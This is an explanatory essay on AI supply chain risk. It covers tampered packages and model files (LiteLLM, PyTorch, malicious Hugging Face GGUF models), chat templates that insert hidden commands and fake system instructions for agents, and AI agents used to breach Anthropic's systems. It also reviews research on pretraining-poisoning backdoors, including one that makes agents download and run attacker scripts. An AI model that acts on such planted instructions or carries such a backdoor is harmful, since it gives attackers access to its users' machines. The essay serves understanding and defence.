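# Could Vulnerabilities in AI Supply Chains Cause Catastrophic or Existential Harm?

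## What an AI supply chain is and what counts as a catastrophe

An AI supply chain is all the software, data, models and services used to build, train and run an AI system. Few AI products come from a single maker. A company that sells a coding assistant may take its training text from public archives of the web, its programming libraries from volunteers, its starting model from a laboratory abroad and its computing power from a cloud provider. Each of these suppliers can change what the product does, and so can anyone who breaks into one of them. Ordinary software has had the same weakness for decades. An attacker who cannot get into a well-guarded company can try to corrupt software that the company downloads and trusts.

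The phrase "AI supply chain" also appears in news about chips, where the concern is that factories or export rules will leave developers short of hardware. A shortage slows AI development. The security concern is tampering, which leaves a system running but changes what it does, possibly without its owner noticing. Some people expect tampering to cause little more than the usual thefts and outages, while others think it could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

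### From web text to a working agent

Composer 2, which the American company Cursor released in March 2026, is a good example because its developers described its parts in some detail. It is an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as running commands as well as writing text. Programmers give it a task and it edits their code. It is no longer the company's newest work. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the two now build models together.

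A language model's training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns from an enormous body of general text. This produces a set of weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. Cursor built on a model that another company had pretrained. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), its researchers tested candidate models on their knowledge of code and picked Kimi K2.5, a model with about 1.04 trillion weights from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

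The general text therefore came with Moonshot's model, which made Moonshot's sources indirect sources for Cursor. Developers at this stage often start from collections that others have gathered and cleaned. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom's A.X K2, another large model of 2026, drew its English web text and code mainly from NVIDIA's Nemotron collections and its text in other languages from a collection named FineWeb2. Such collections draw on a very large number of websites, whose owners have no contract with the company that eventually sells the model.

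Cursor then trained Kimi K2.5 further, first on data that was mostly code and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Post-training means the later stages of training that shape a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. A Cursor vice-president said in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* that about a quarter of the computing for the final model went into Moonshot's base and the rest into Cursor's own training. For that training, Cursor used NVIDIA's chips, a good deal of its own code, and two open-source programs, PyTorch and Ray, which began at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, respectively. PyTorch and Ray are dependencies, meaning software made by others that a program needs in order to work.

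The weights spent much of this time in transit. After every training step, Cursor uploaded the latest changes, a few gigabytes, to a shared bucket in S3, Amazon's cloud storage service. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms, downloaded the changes at sites in the United States and Europe, rebuilt the full model from them and ran it on the next batch of practice tasks. This kind of storage is an easily overlooked part of the supply chain. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, warns that loose permissions or weak digital signatures on stored weights could let an insider alter them and compromise many applications downstream.

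According to a Moonshot statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Fireworks also gave Cursor access to the base model, Kimi K2.5, through its hosted platform for reinforcement learning and inference (running a trained model to get answers from it).

Once in use, Composer 2 can read and edit files, run commands, and search a codebase or the web. According to handyai's *Model Drop* (2026), its successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi checkpoint and can also call outside services through MCP, a common standard for such connections. Every service it calls is another supplier. Every web page it reads during a task is also a supplier in a sense, since the Coalition for Secure AI counts reference documents with hidden instructions among the ways to attack a model.

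Customers could see little of this. Cursor left Kimi out of its launch announcement and confirmed the connection only after users spotted references to it, eWeek reported. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the data Cursor added in its own training of Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. A buyer who wanted a record of where each component of the model came from and what was done to it, known as its provenance, would have had to piece much of it together from technical papers and social media.

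### Readable code and unreadable weights

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) divides the parts of this chain into symbolic and trained artifacts, which differ in how much an inspector can learn from their contents. Symbolic artifacts, such as training scripts, configuration files and the standing instructions that developers write for a model, are explicit logic written by people or programs, so a competent reader can work out what they will do. Trained artifacts are weights and whatever developers derive from weights. Their behaviour comes from data and a partly random training process, and nobody can infer it from inspection alone.

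A reviewer can search a suspicious script for the line that sends passwords to a stranger's server, but the Kimi K2.5 checkpoint is a trillion numbers, with no line that corresponds to an instruction. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that a model's knowledge is spread across its connections, whereas a conventional program keeps sensitive information at particular places in memory. Developers therefore learn what a model does mostly by running it and watching. This leaves room for a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition chosen by an attacker. The text or circumstance that activates the backdoor is called the trigger, and testers who never come across it see a normal model.

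Developers also derive new models from trained artifacts by fine-tuning a checkpoint, compressing it, merging it with another, or training a smaller model to imitate it. Cesarano and Monperrus class the results as trained artifacts too. If a base model had a backdoor that survived the later training, the products built on it would have it too, and their makers could read every line of their own code without finding it, because it would be in the weights. Cesarano and Monperrus trace four gaps in existing software defences to this one difference between code and weights.

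The difference is easy to overstate, because often nobody has read the code that is available to read. The same two researchers, at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, measured how much software a complete AI system rests on. They listed the jobs such a system needs done, from collecting data to serving answers, and had a language model suggest open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a first-hand source, such as a laboratory's engineering blog, documented its use in production. That left 48 projects, which declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Following the chain of dependencies to the end gave 11,508 packages. The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code. The packages behind them, which an operator doesn't choose directly, contain another 309 million, nearly four times as many, for a total of about 392 million.

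The total could be too low or too high for any one company's system. It could be too low because Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace the indirect dependencies of projects written in C and C++, and could not capture software that loads only at run time, such as graphics drivers. It could be too high because their stack is a composite, and a given company may run only a fraction of it. A count of packages also doesn't measure how many an attacker could corrupt. But 392 million lines is far more than any team could review by hand. Of the 82.6 million lines in the 48 projects, 51 million belong to shared infrastructure, such as software for packaging and monitoring programs. Data collection, training and serving all depend on this infrastructure, so an attacker who corrupts a component there could affect all three stages.

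### Three levels of harm

"Catastrophe" can mean anything from a bad industrial accident to the end of humanity. An argument that holds for one may not hold for the other, so we should distinguish three levels of catastrophe.

The lowest threshold is a legal one, set by California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures "more than 50 people", or that destroys or damages property worth more than $1 billion. An incident could therefore qualify without killing anyone. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

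Harm of that size meets the definition only if the model also did one of three things: gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. If a corrupted software package shut down hospitals and no frontier model materially contributed, the incident would fall outside the definition, however many patients died. The two figures are still useful for measuring the size of harm in cases the statute does not cover.

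A separate provision of SB 53, on "critical safety incidents", covers tampering more directly. These incidents include unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, even if fewer than 50 people are harmed. The developer must report such an incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it.

A global catastrophe is harm on the order of millions of deaths or trillions of dollars. A million deaths is twenty thousand times the statute's figure, and a trillion dollars is a thousand times its figure. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term prospects, for instance under a tyranny that nobody could ever remove. It differs from a global catastrophe more in its permanence than in the number of dead. If a disaster killed a billion people but the survivors rebuilt, it would be a global catastrophe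 but not an existential one.

The answer to whether tampering could cause a catastrophe may well differ between these levels, because each is harder to reach than the one before. An attack on one chemical plant or one bank might be enough to cross the legal threshold. A global catastrophe requires either a great many systems to fail together or a single failure that leads to something like a pandemic or a war. An existential catastrophe also requires something that keeps any survivors from ever recovering. The evidence is weaker for the higher levels too. Past software attacks are fairly direct evidence about whether an attack could cause a billion dollars of damage. Nobody has observed an existential catastrophe, so the case for one has to rest on experiments with parts of the path and reasoning about the rest. A person can consistently think that an attacker could easily cross the legal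 threshold and that an existential catastrophe is very unlikely.

### The five steps to a disaster

At every level, an attack through the supply chain has to complete the same five steps:

1. Tampering enters. Someone alters a dataset, a package, a checkpoint or a service that other people will use.
2. It escapes detection, by the supplier and by everyone who builds on the component, for as long as the attacker needs.
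3. It reaches important systems. A corrupted model that only hobbyists run has little to damage.
4. It causes serious harm there. The altered component has to work as intended, or go wrong in some worse way, with enough access to matter.
5. The harm cannot be stopped or reversed in time.

An attack has to complete all five steps, so its chance of success can be no higher than the chance of the least likely step. Proof that an attacker can easily corrupt a model establishes only the first step. The need for all five steps lowers the risk, but by less than the number suggests, because attackers can try many suppliers and need to compromise only one. The steps are also not independent, because a highly capable model with a hidden purpose might help to conceal itself, spread and resist removal.

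The fifth step differs most between levels. Nobody can reverse a death, so at the legal threshold "in time" may mean minutes. A global catastrophe would often unfold more slowly, giving people a chance to disconnect machines and fall back on older methods. A catastrophe is existential only if every attempt at recovery fails, including any made decades later.

An attack on Cursor in October 2026 followed part of this path. It began with an access key that Fireworks AI held, according to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026). The key gave access to old records of coding agents' work, some of which still contained credentials for other services. The attackers used those credentials to get into more of Cursor's systems, and they used a stolen credential for Cursor's add-on marketplace to publish doctored copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.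 The copies stayed up for about 11 hours on October 29, based on the times in Bot Mutiny's *Cursor* (2026). They affected at most 5,000 users, according to Cursor's *Security notice*.

The tampering went undetected for most of a working day and reached the computers of people who write software for others, which are important systems by most standards. It largely failed there because of a programming error. The doctored copies collected details about each machine and tried to set up lasting remote access for the attackers. According to the Japanese version of Cursor's notice, the error meant that this access could work only in the rare case that a user had started Cursor with administrator rights.

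## Malicious code in AI software packages and model files

The doctored copies of Claude Code could act on Cursor users' computers because a program normally runs with the permissions of whoever starts it. If a programmer can open a file of passwords, so can any program they run. The same is true of the packages inside a program and, in some cases, the model files it loads.

### How a download becomes running code

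Most AI software is written in Python, and most Python packages come from a public archive called PyPI. One command fetches a package and its dependencies. A package's code usually runs when a program loads it, but a package can also install a small file that Python executes every time it starts. According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), attackers used such a file in the LiteLLM package in March 2026, so their code ran on any machine where the package was installed, even if no program loaded it.

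In December 2022, an attacker targeted PyTorch, the training software that Cursor later used for Composer 2, without needing access to PyTorch's own systems. PyTorch's maintainers publish a preview build every night for testing. It depended on a package called torchtriton, which they kept in their own archive. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and the standard installation tool gave that copy priority. People who installed the preview on Linux between December 25 and December 30 could therefore get the attacker's version, which collected files from their home directories, including the keys that programmers use to log in to other machines. The malicious code ran only if a program imported the package, and the stable release of PyTorch was unaffected. The maintainers then renamed the package and registered the old name on PyPI.

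Model weights are only numbers, but many older model files store them in a Python format called pickle, which can also hold code that runs when the file loads. In February 2024, researchers reported about a hundred models with such code on Hugging Face, the main public library for sharing models, according to Cesarano and Monperrus. Hugging Face scans uploads for this code, but heise's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious pickle files that the scanners missed, one of which looked like a test of the method. A newer format, safetensors, stores the numbers without any code.

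A safe format for the weights doesn't protect users from scripts that come with the model. Some models need custom code to run, and the loading software will fetch and execute the publisher's scripts if the user switches on a setting that trusts them. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) studied this practice on five model-sharing platforms and call it a critical security concern. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model that exploited the setting. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent had built the model, which contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine the agent had used to build it and exposed the agent's own access key and database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories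 that day, and JFrog found no real victims.

Other attackers ask the user to run a script. In May 2026, one of the top trending repositories on Hugging Face was a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model with a near-identical description and a malicious loading script. It showed more than 200,000 downloads in a day, but HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) calls that figure "likely artificially inflated".

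### Why attackers choose AI tools

An AI application needs credentials (the passwords and keys that software presents to prove it has permission) for the cloud that hosts it, the repositories that hold its code and the companies whose models it calls. LiteLLM, which attackers compromised twice in 2026, is an open-source gateway that lets a program send requests to models from many companies through a single interface, so it handles the keys for all of them. According to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise*, a compromise there exposes a company's accounts with every model provider the company uses.

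Agents add more connections, which rely on new software. Researchers at the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in programs built around MCP, the standard that Composer 2.5 and many other agents use to call outside services. Matthews (2026) reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that developers had fixed the five flaws the firm made public, but many of the others were still open in late November. The researchers found the flaws in controlled experiments and didn't report any criminal use.

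If stolen credentials belong to a programmer who maintains a popular package, the thief can also use them to publish a malicious version and collect credentials from everyone who installs it. In May 2026, a coordinated attack put malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages into public archives, according to LiteLLM (2026). One of the Python packages was the official one from Mistral, the French AI company. LiteLLM had been affected by an attack in March, but it escaped this one because it doesn't use Mistral's package.

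### LiteLLM in March 2026

Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces the March attack on LiteLLM to tampering with Trivy, an open-source security scanner. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests and packages each new version. On March 19, attackers changed the version labels in a Trivy repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site, so that the labels pointed to a malicious release.

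The malicious Trivy scanner obtained the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM because of how LiteLLM had set up its pipeline. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, explained in *Security Townhall Updates* that the pipeline didn't require a fixed, previously checked version of Trivy. All the steps also shared one environment, so the scanner could read the credentials stored there.

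On March 24 the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. They did not change the project's source code on GitHub, so a customer who read every line of it would not have found the malicious code.

The malicious versions searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and other secrets, encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. According to a notice from the security project Openwall (2026), the malicious code also installed a backdoor, meaning a hidden way into the computer rather than hidden behaviour in a model. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The malware would probably have lasted longer if the attackers had not made a mistake. Their code launched a new Python process, which triggered the code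 again and launched another process, until one user's computer ran out of memory. The user, McMahon, traced the problem to LiteLLM and published the finding, and word spread among programmers within the hour.

Whether a company was exposed depended on how it installed LiteLLM. Anyone who requested the package that day without specifying a version could have received a compromised one. So could people who installed it unknowingly because an agent framework or other tool depended on it. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were safe because the image specified exact versions of its dependencies.

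The theft could have mattered a good deal to companies that supply training data. With the right credentials, a thief could read a supplier's datasets and, with write permission, change them before an AI developer trained on them. LiteLLM's account describes the conditions that put users at risk but names no victims, so it does not establish whether the attackers went on to breach any data supplier. It describes a program for copying secrets, but the backdoor could also have let the attackers change data. According to Halborn's *Explained* (2026), the attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, allegedly partnered with another criminal group, Lapsus$, to profit from what they had stolen. If so, they wanted money and would have seen a supplier's data mainly as something to sell or hold for ransom.

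### LiteLLM in October 2026

The second attack bypassed all the security changes LiteLLM had made after March. LiteLLM had replaced its publishing credentials, rebuilt its pipeline with separate environments for separate steps, and begun signing its container images so that users could check where a copy came from.

On May 27, someone at LiteLLM accidentally committed a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to a platform the company used to run its own AI agents. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), nobody cancelled the master key.

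On October 10 an attacker used it. The platform's agents had a GitHub token, a credential that let them propose changes to code. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited its permissions, so it gave the attacker an owner's powers over every repository. The attacker used those powers to steal tokens from two engineers, deleted the records of the operation minutes later, and then took no visible action for eleven days.

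Earlier in the week of October 21, LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule to get releases out faster. Previously, an authorised engineer had to start each release and a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office had to approve it, so a remote attacker couldn't approve one. Under the new rule, any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker, who had two engineers' tokens, redirected the pipeline to a lookalike repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen, then used one token to start the release and the other to approve it.

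LiteLLM said that "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version. Attackers similarly used the software company SolarWinds to distribute their code in 2020. A signature can show that a file came from the expected pipeline, but it doesn't protect users when an attacker controls that pipeline.

The release reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on October 21. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported it 26 minutes later, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. The container images, which had been safe in March, were malicious this time, and LiteLLM finished removing or replacing them at 14:20. Customers on the private enterprise release were not affected.

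Like the March malware, the October release combined theft with a backdoor. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) describes both parts. The stealer took cloud credentials, private keys, browser data and the files where AI development tools store their logins. It could also extract saved keys and model settings from a running LiteLLM gateway. The backdoor stayed in the background, checked a GitHub page every hour for instructions and ran whatever code the attacker supplied. Victims can end the theft by changing the stolen passwords, but an attacker who can run any code on a machine can later use it for purposes not planned at the time of the attack.

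### Five malicious models among 3.27 million

Both LiteLLM attacks hit one widely used package. Model libraries pose a different problem because anyone can add to them, and millions of people have. On November 26, 2026, a researcher who goes by Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026) reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that five models from two accounts were malicious and had been downloaded 2,428 times in total.

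All five were in GGUF, a common format for running models on one's own computer. Every GGUF file includes a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. A template can insert text that never appears in the chat window, and both accounts abused this.

An account called Mir2k uploaded two "uncensored" models with a Windows program attached after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that loading software does not read. For the first few days the templates contained nothing malicious. On the day of the scan, the account changed them so that the models would open every reply with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it would unpack the hidden program, which could steal browser passwords, target cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes and webcam images, and mine cryptocurrency while the machine was idle. The other account,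 timdedid, targeted agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", its template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. Nobody recovered the rest of that attack, so its purpose is unknown.

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face held 226,310 repositories in the GGUF format at the time, so the five malicious ones were about one in 45,000. The number of people harmed was probably well below the 2,428 downloads, since one person can download a file several times. Loading the files also did nothing by itself, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The victim had to paste the command into a terminal or have given an agent permission to run commands, and copies of the Mir2k models from before November 26 lacked the template that produced the command.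 Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. On that day, however, Ollama, another distributor of models, still offered an identical copy of one malicious file, which had 173 downloads, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026).

The 0.002% figure covers only what one method could detect on one day. It excludes JFrog's 13 repositories because Hugging Face had taken them down two days earlier. The scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them, and Düzgün's detection tool looks for suspicious templates and surplus data in the file. A backdoor trained into the weights would leave neither sign. Düzgün's tool also repairs infected files by rebuilding them with the weights unchanged, so such a backdoor would remain after the repair.

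According to The Next Web (2026), the security company Protect AI, which scans models in partnership with Hugging Face, has flagged about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of the more than four million models it examined. That is around 1.3% of models, several hundred times Düzgün's rate. However, Protect AI may flag a file only because it could carry code, whereas Düzgün counted files with an identifiable attack in them. Düzgün's figure is therefore the better guide to how many people had planted this sort of malware in GGUF files. We can learn little about tampered weights from either figure.

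### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

The companies that train the most capable models have better security than most of LiteLLM's users, but they also buy ordinary business software. In October 2026 a startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, through flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. Former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier. It was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws.

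*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages. Some of the messages discussed advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on the Washington Post's reading of Cathedral's draft report. Anthropic confirmed that the intruders also reached business contact details for some customers and basic account records. The company said they did not reach model weights, the code of its AI systems, or customers' conversations with its models.

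The two companies disagree about how much Cathedral's break-in matters, though not that it happened. Cathedral argued that ordinary weaknesses in business software were enough to endanger the infrastructure of one of the most advanced organisations in the country, and that American companies should take this as a warning. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the bounty programme's rules and had not disclosed everything it did inside the systems. It also said Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the commercial tools. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Cathedral said it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to a minimum.

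Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. Cathedral sells security tools to companies and the US government, and Anthropic was weeks away from its stock market debut. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation and took a position between theirs. He thought that the researchers had found a significant problem, that every company struggles with outside software connected to its systems, and that Anthropic could have managed it better.

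The intrusion's relevance to catastrophic risk depends mainly on how far it got. According to Anthropic, Cathedral did not reach the weights or code of the company's AI systems, and Cathedral's reported findings include neither. That is some evidence that a leading laboratory keeps its office systems separate from its most valuable ones. It is weaker evidence that the separation would stop a spy, because a bounty hunter is supposed to stop and report, while a spy would have used the salaries and Slack messages to choose which engineers to target next.

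### What access to a training system would add

Getting malicious code into the AI supply chain is not hard. Criminals did it repeatedly in 2026, sometimes with a stolen key and sometimes with only a free account. Nearly all the harm that investigators have described is theft or preparation for theft. It falls far short of the lowest of the three levels of catastrophe, which is set at 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

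Criminals can be expected to choose theft, since they can quickly turn passwords and cryptocurrency into money. Defenders are also most likely to notice theft, because stolen data has to leave the victim's network and because thieves in a hurry make mistakes like the one that crashed McMahon's computer. Some attackers have other aims. The person behind the XZ Utils attack spent years earning the trust of an open-source project's maintainers before planting a backdoor in it, and the creators of the NotPetya malware spread it through accounting software in 2017 to destroy data. The background program in October's LiteLLM release would have been as useful for sabotage as for theft.

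If such a program were running inside a system that trains models, the attacker could steal the weights, which are far more valuable than a password. The attacker could also alter the training data, the rules that score the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, or a stored checkpoint. Cursor passes weight updates through a shared storage bucket after every training step, which might give an attacker many opportunities to make such changes.

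The victim would then have a harder job than LiteLLM, which in March compared each published file in its last 20 releases with its source code and declared them clean. A developer can't check a model by retraining it and comparing the results because, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain, training doesn't produce exactly the same weights twice. A digital fingerprint can show that a checkpoint hasn't changed since someone recorded the fingerprint, but not that the checkpoint came from training that nobody had tampered with. The company could delete the malicious package, replace every password and still have an altered model, which would go on behaving as the attacker intended wherever it ran. The safe remedy would be to return to a checkpoint from before the break-in and repeat the training since then, but the company would have to know when the break-in began, and October's attacker had deleted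 the records.

Such an attack is much harder than anything in the LiteLLM cases. The attacker would need to get from an engineer's laptop or a gateway server into the training system, and then know which change would produce the desired behaviour without harming the model's performance or alerting its testers. While a stolen password works immediately, an altered training run might take weeks to produce a model, and the developer might discard that model for unrelated reasons.

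## Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. An attacker may be able to do this without breaking into the training system, by publishing text where developers will collect it. The danger depends on how much text the attacker has to get in and whether the planted behaviour survives the rest of training.

### How a model learns a hidden association

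In pretraining, a model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words (unrelated to the GitHub tokens stolen from LiteLLM). It predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the real next token more likely. If a strange phrase appears in a few hundred documents and gibberish always follows it, the model gradually learns to continue the phrase with gibberish. The rest of the training text doesn't contain the phrase, so it does little to undo this, and the model behaves normally whenever the phrase is absent.

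Outsiders can add such documents because pretraining needs far more text than any developer could write or check. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a public web archive. Each monthly release holds roughly two billion pieces of content, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that FineWeb comes entirely from Common Crawl. FineWeb is a sister collection of FineWeb2, which supplied some of the training data for SK Telecom's A.X K2. Anyone who can add text to a page that the archive visits has some chance of getting it into a model's training data.

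*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2025) was the first study to test whether an attacker could compromise a language model during pre-training. It assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data. If attackers always needed a fixed percentage, large models would be fairly safe, because at 0.1% an attacker would have to plant a billion tokens in a trillion-token dataset.

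### 250 documents for gibberish

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly matters for a simple backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Larger models were trained on more text, as is usual, up to 260 billion tokens for the largest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each contained a passage of ordinary text followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

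The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by how unpredictable the model's output became after the trigger, and the increase was several times what they considered a noticeable breakdown. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

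The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage of the training data in two other tests. In one, the team resumed training a public model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

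The main backdoor behaviour was very simple. Producing gibberish makes a model useless for a while, but it doesn't make the model do anything for the attacker. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it as soon as pretraining ended, whereas many backdoors can be measured only after further training. They did not assess whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a smaller test in an appendix, their pretraining attacks did not persist through post-training, and further clean pretraining slowly weakened the German backdoor. Anthropic, which took part in the study, said in its summary that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

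### A backdoor that runs commands

A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more dangerous behaviour and included post-training. The researchers, all from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, of which 0.1% was poison. The post-training contained no poison. The models learned from example conversations and command-line tasks, then from safe answers paired with worse ones, and finally by reinforcement learning on more command-line tasks. This turned each model into a small agent that operates a computer by writing commands.

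The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and executes it. The attacker can change the script at any time without changing the command. A model that has memorised this one command could therefore give the attacker continuing access to any machine it works on, within the limits of the agent's permissions.

Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. The first was a string of unusual punctuation that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The second was any file path containing a particular company's name (they used Anthropic). Such a path could appear in the victim's own requests, so the attacker would not need to do anything after the poisoning. This trigger would also target one organisation, even if thousands of others used the same model.

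They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents were sample conversations in which an agent meets the trigger and responds with the command. Others stated the connection in ordinary prose, as if it were a routine fact about how some computer system worked. The prose worked far better. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-weight model had an attack success rate (the share of triggered tests in which it did what the attacker intended) of 92.7% after prose poisoning and 3.2% after sample conversations. The researchers suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a pattern of response but leaves a learned "fact" in place. Ordinary prose is also harder for defenders to filter out.

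The 92.7% is the share of tests in which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The table shows this rate and the single-attempt success rate for models poisoned with prose, both measured after all post-training.

| Model size (weights) | File path, any of 32 | File path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
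| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes sense when the attacker wants to get into any machine they can, since a popular agent would encounter the trigger many times. But it exaggerates the danger from an attack that must work at a particular moment. Repetition also helps less than the single-attempt rate suggests. If every attempt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance, at least one of 32 would succeed roughly 40% of the time. The measured figure is 10.5%, evidently because some requests set off the backdoor fairly often and most almost never do.

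The gap between the triggers may be partly due to how they were tested. The file-path tests were requests to set up a system, where downloading and running a script is natural. For the rare string, the team used unrelated tasks and deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. The tests without a trigger also used other kinds of task, so they don't show how often a poisoned model would give the command in response to a setup request that didn't mention the company.

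The poisoned models showed no loss of ability. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. After post-training, they did about as well as the clean model on ordinary command-line tasks. They never produced the malicious command on the main set of these tasks, and on a second set the prose-poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts.

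Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and the first stage, training on example conversations, made the backdoor much stronger. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after this stage, probably because the pretrained model could not yet handle the format used to request commands in the tests.

### From 250 documents to 500,000

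Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-weight model still produced the command in 1.4% of tests with the rare string. This was a single run, and another run with 50,000 documents scored lower (0.8%), so the exact figures mean little. The team also gave the model 1,000 tasks with the trigger and 32 attempts at each. It produced the command in about 22 of the 32,000 attempts (0.07%). It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was probably real but very weak.

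The 2,500 documents were 0.0005% of the training text. The main experiments used 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to make models produce gibberish. When Hu and colleagues tried 250, the attack success rate after post-training was 0.0% in every run, with either trigger.

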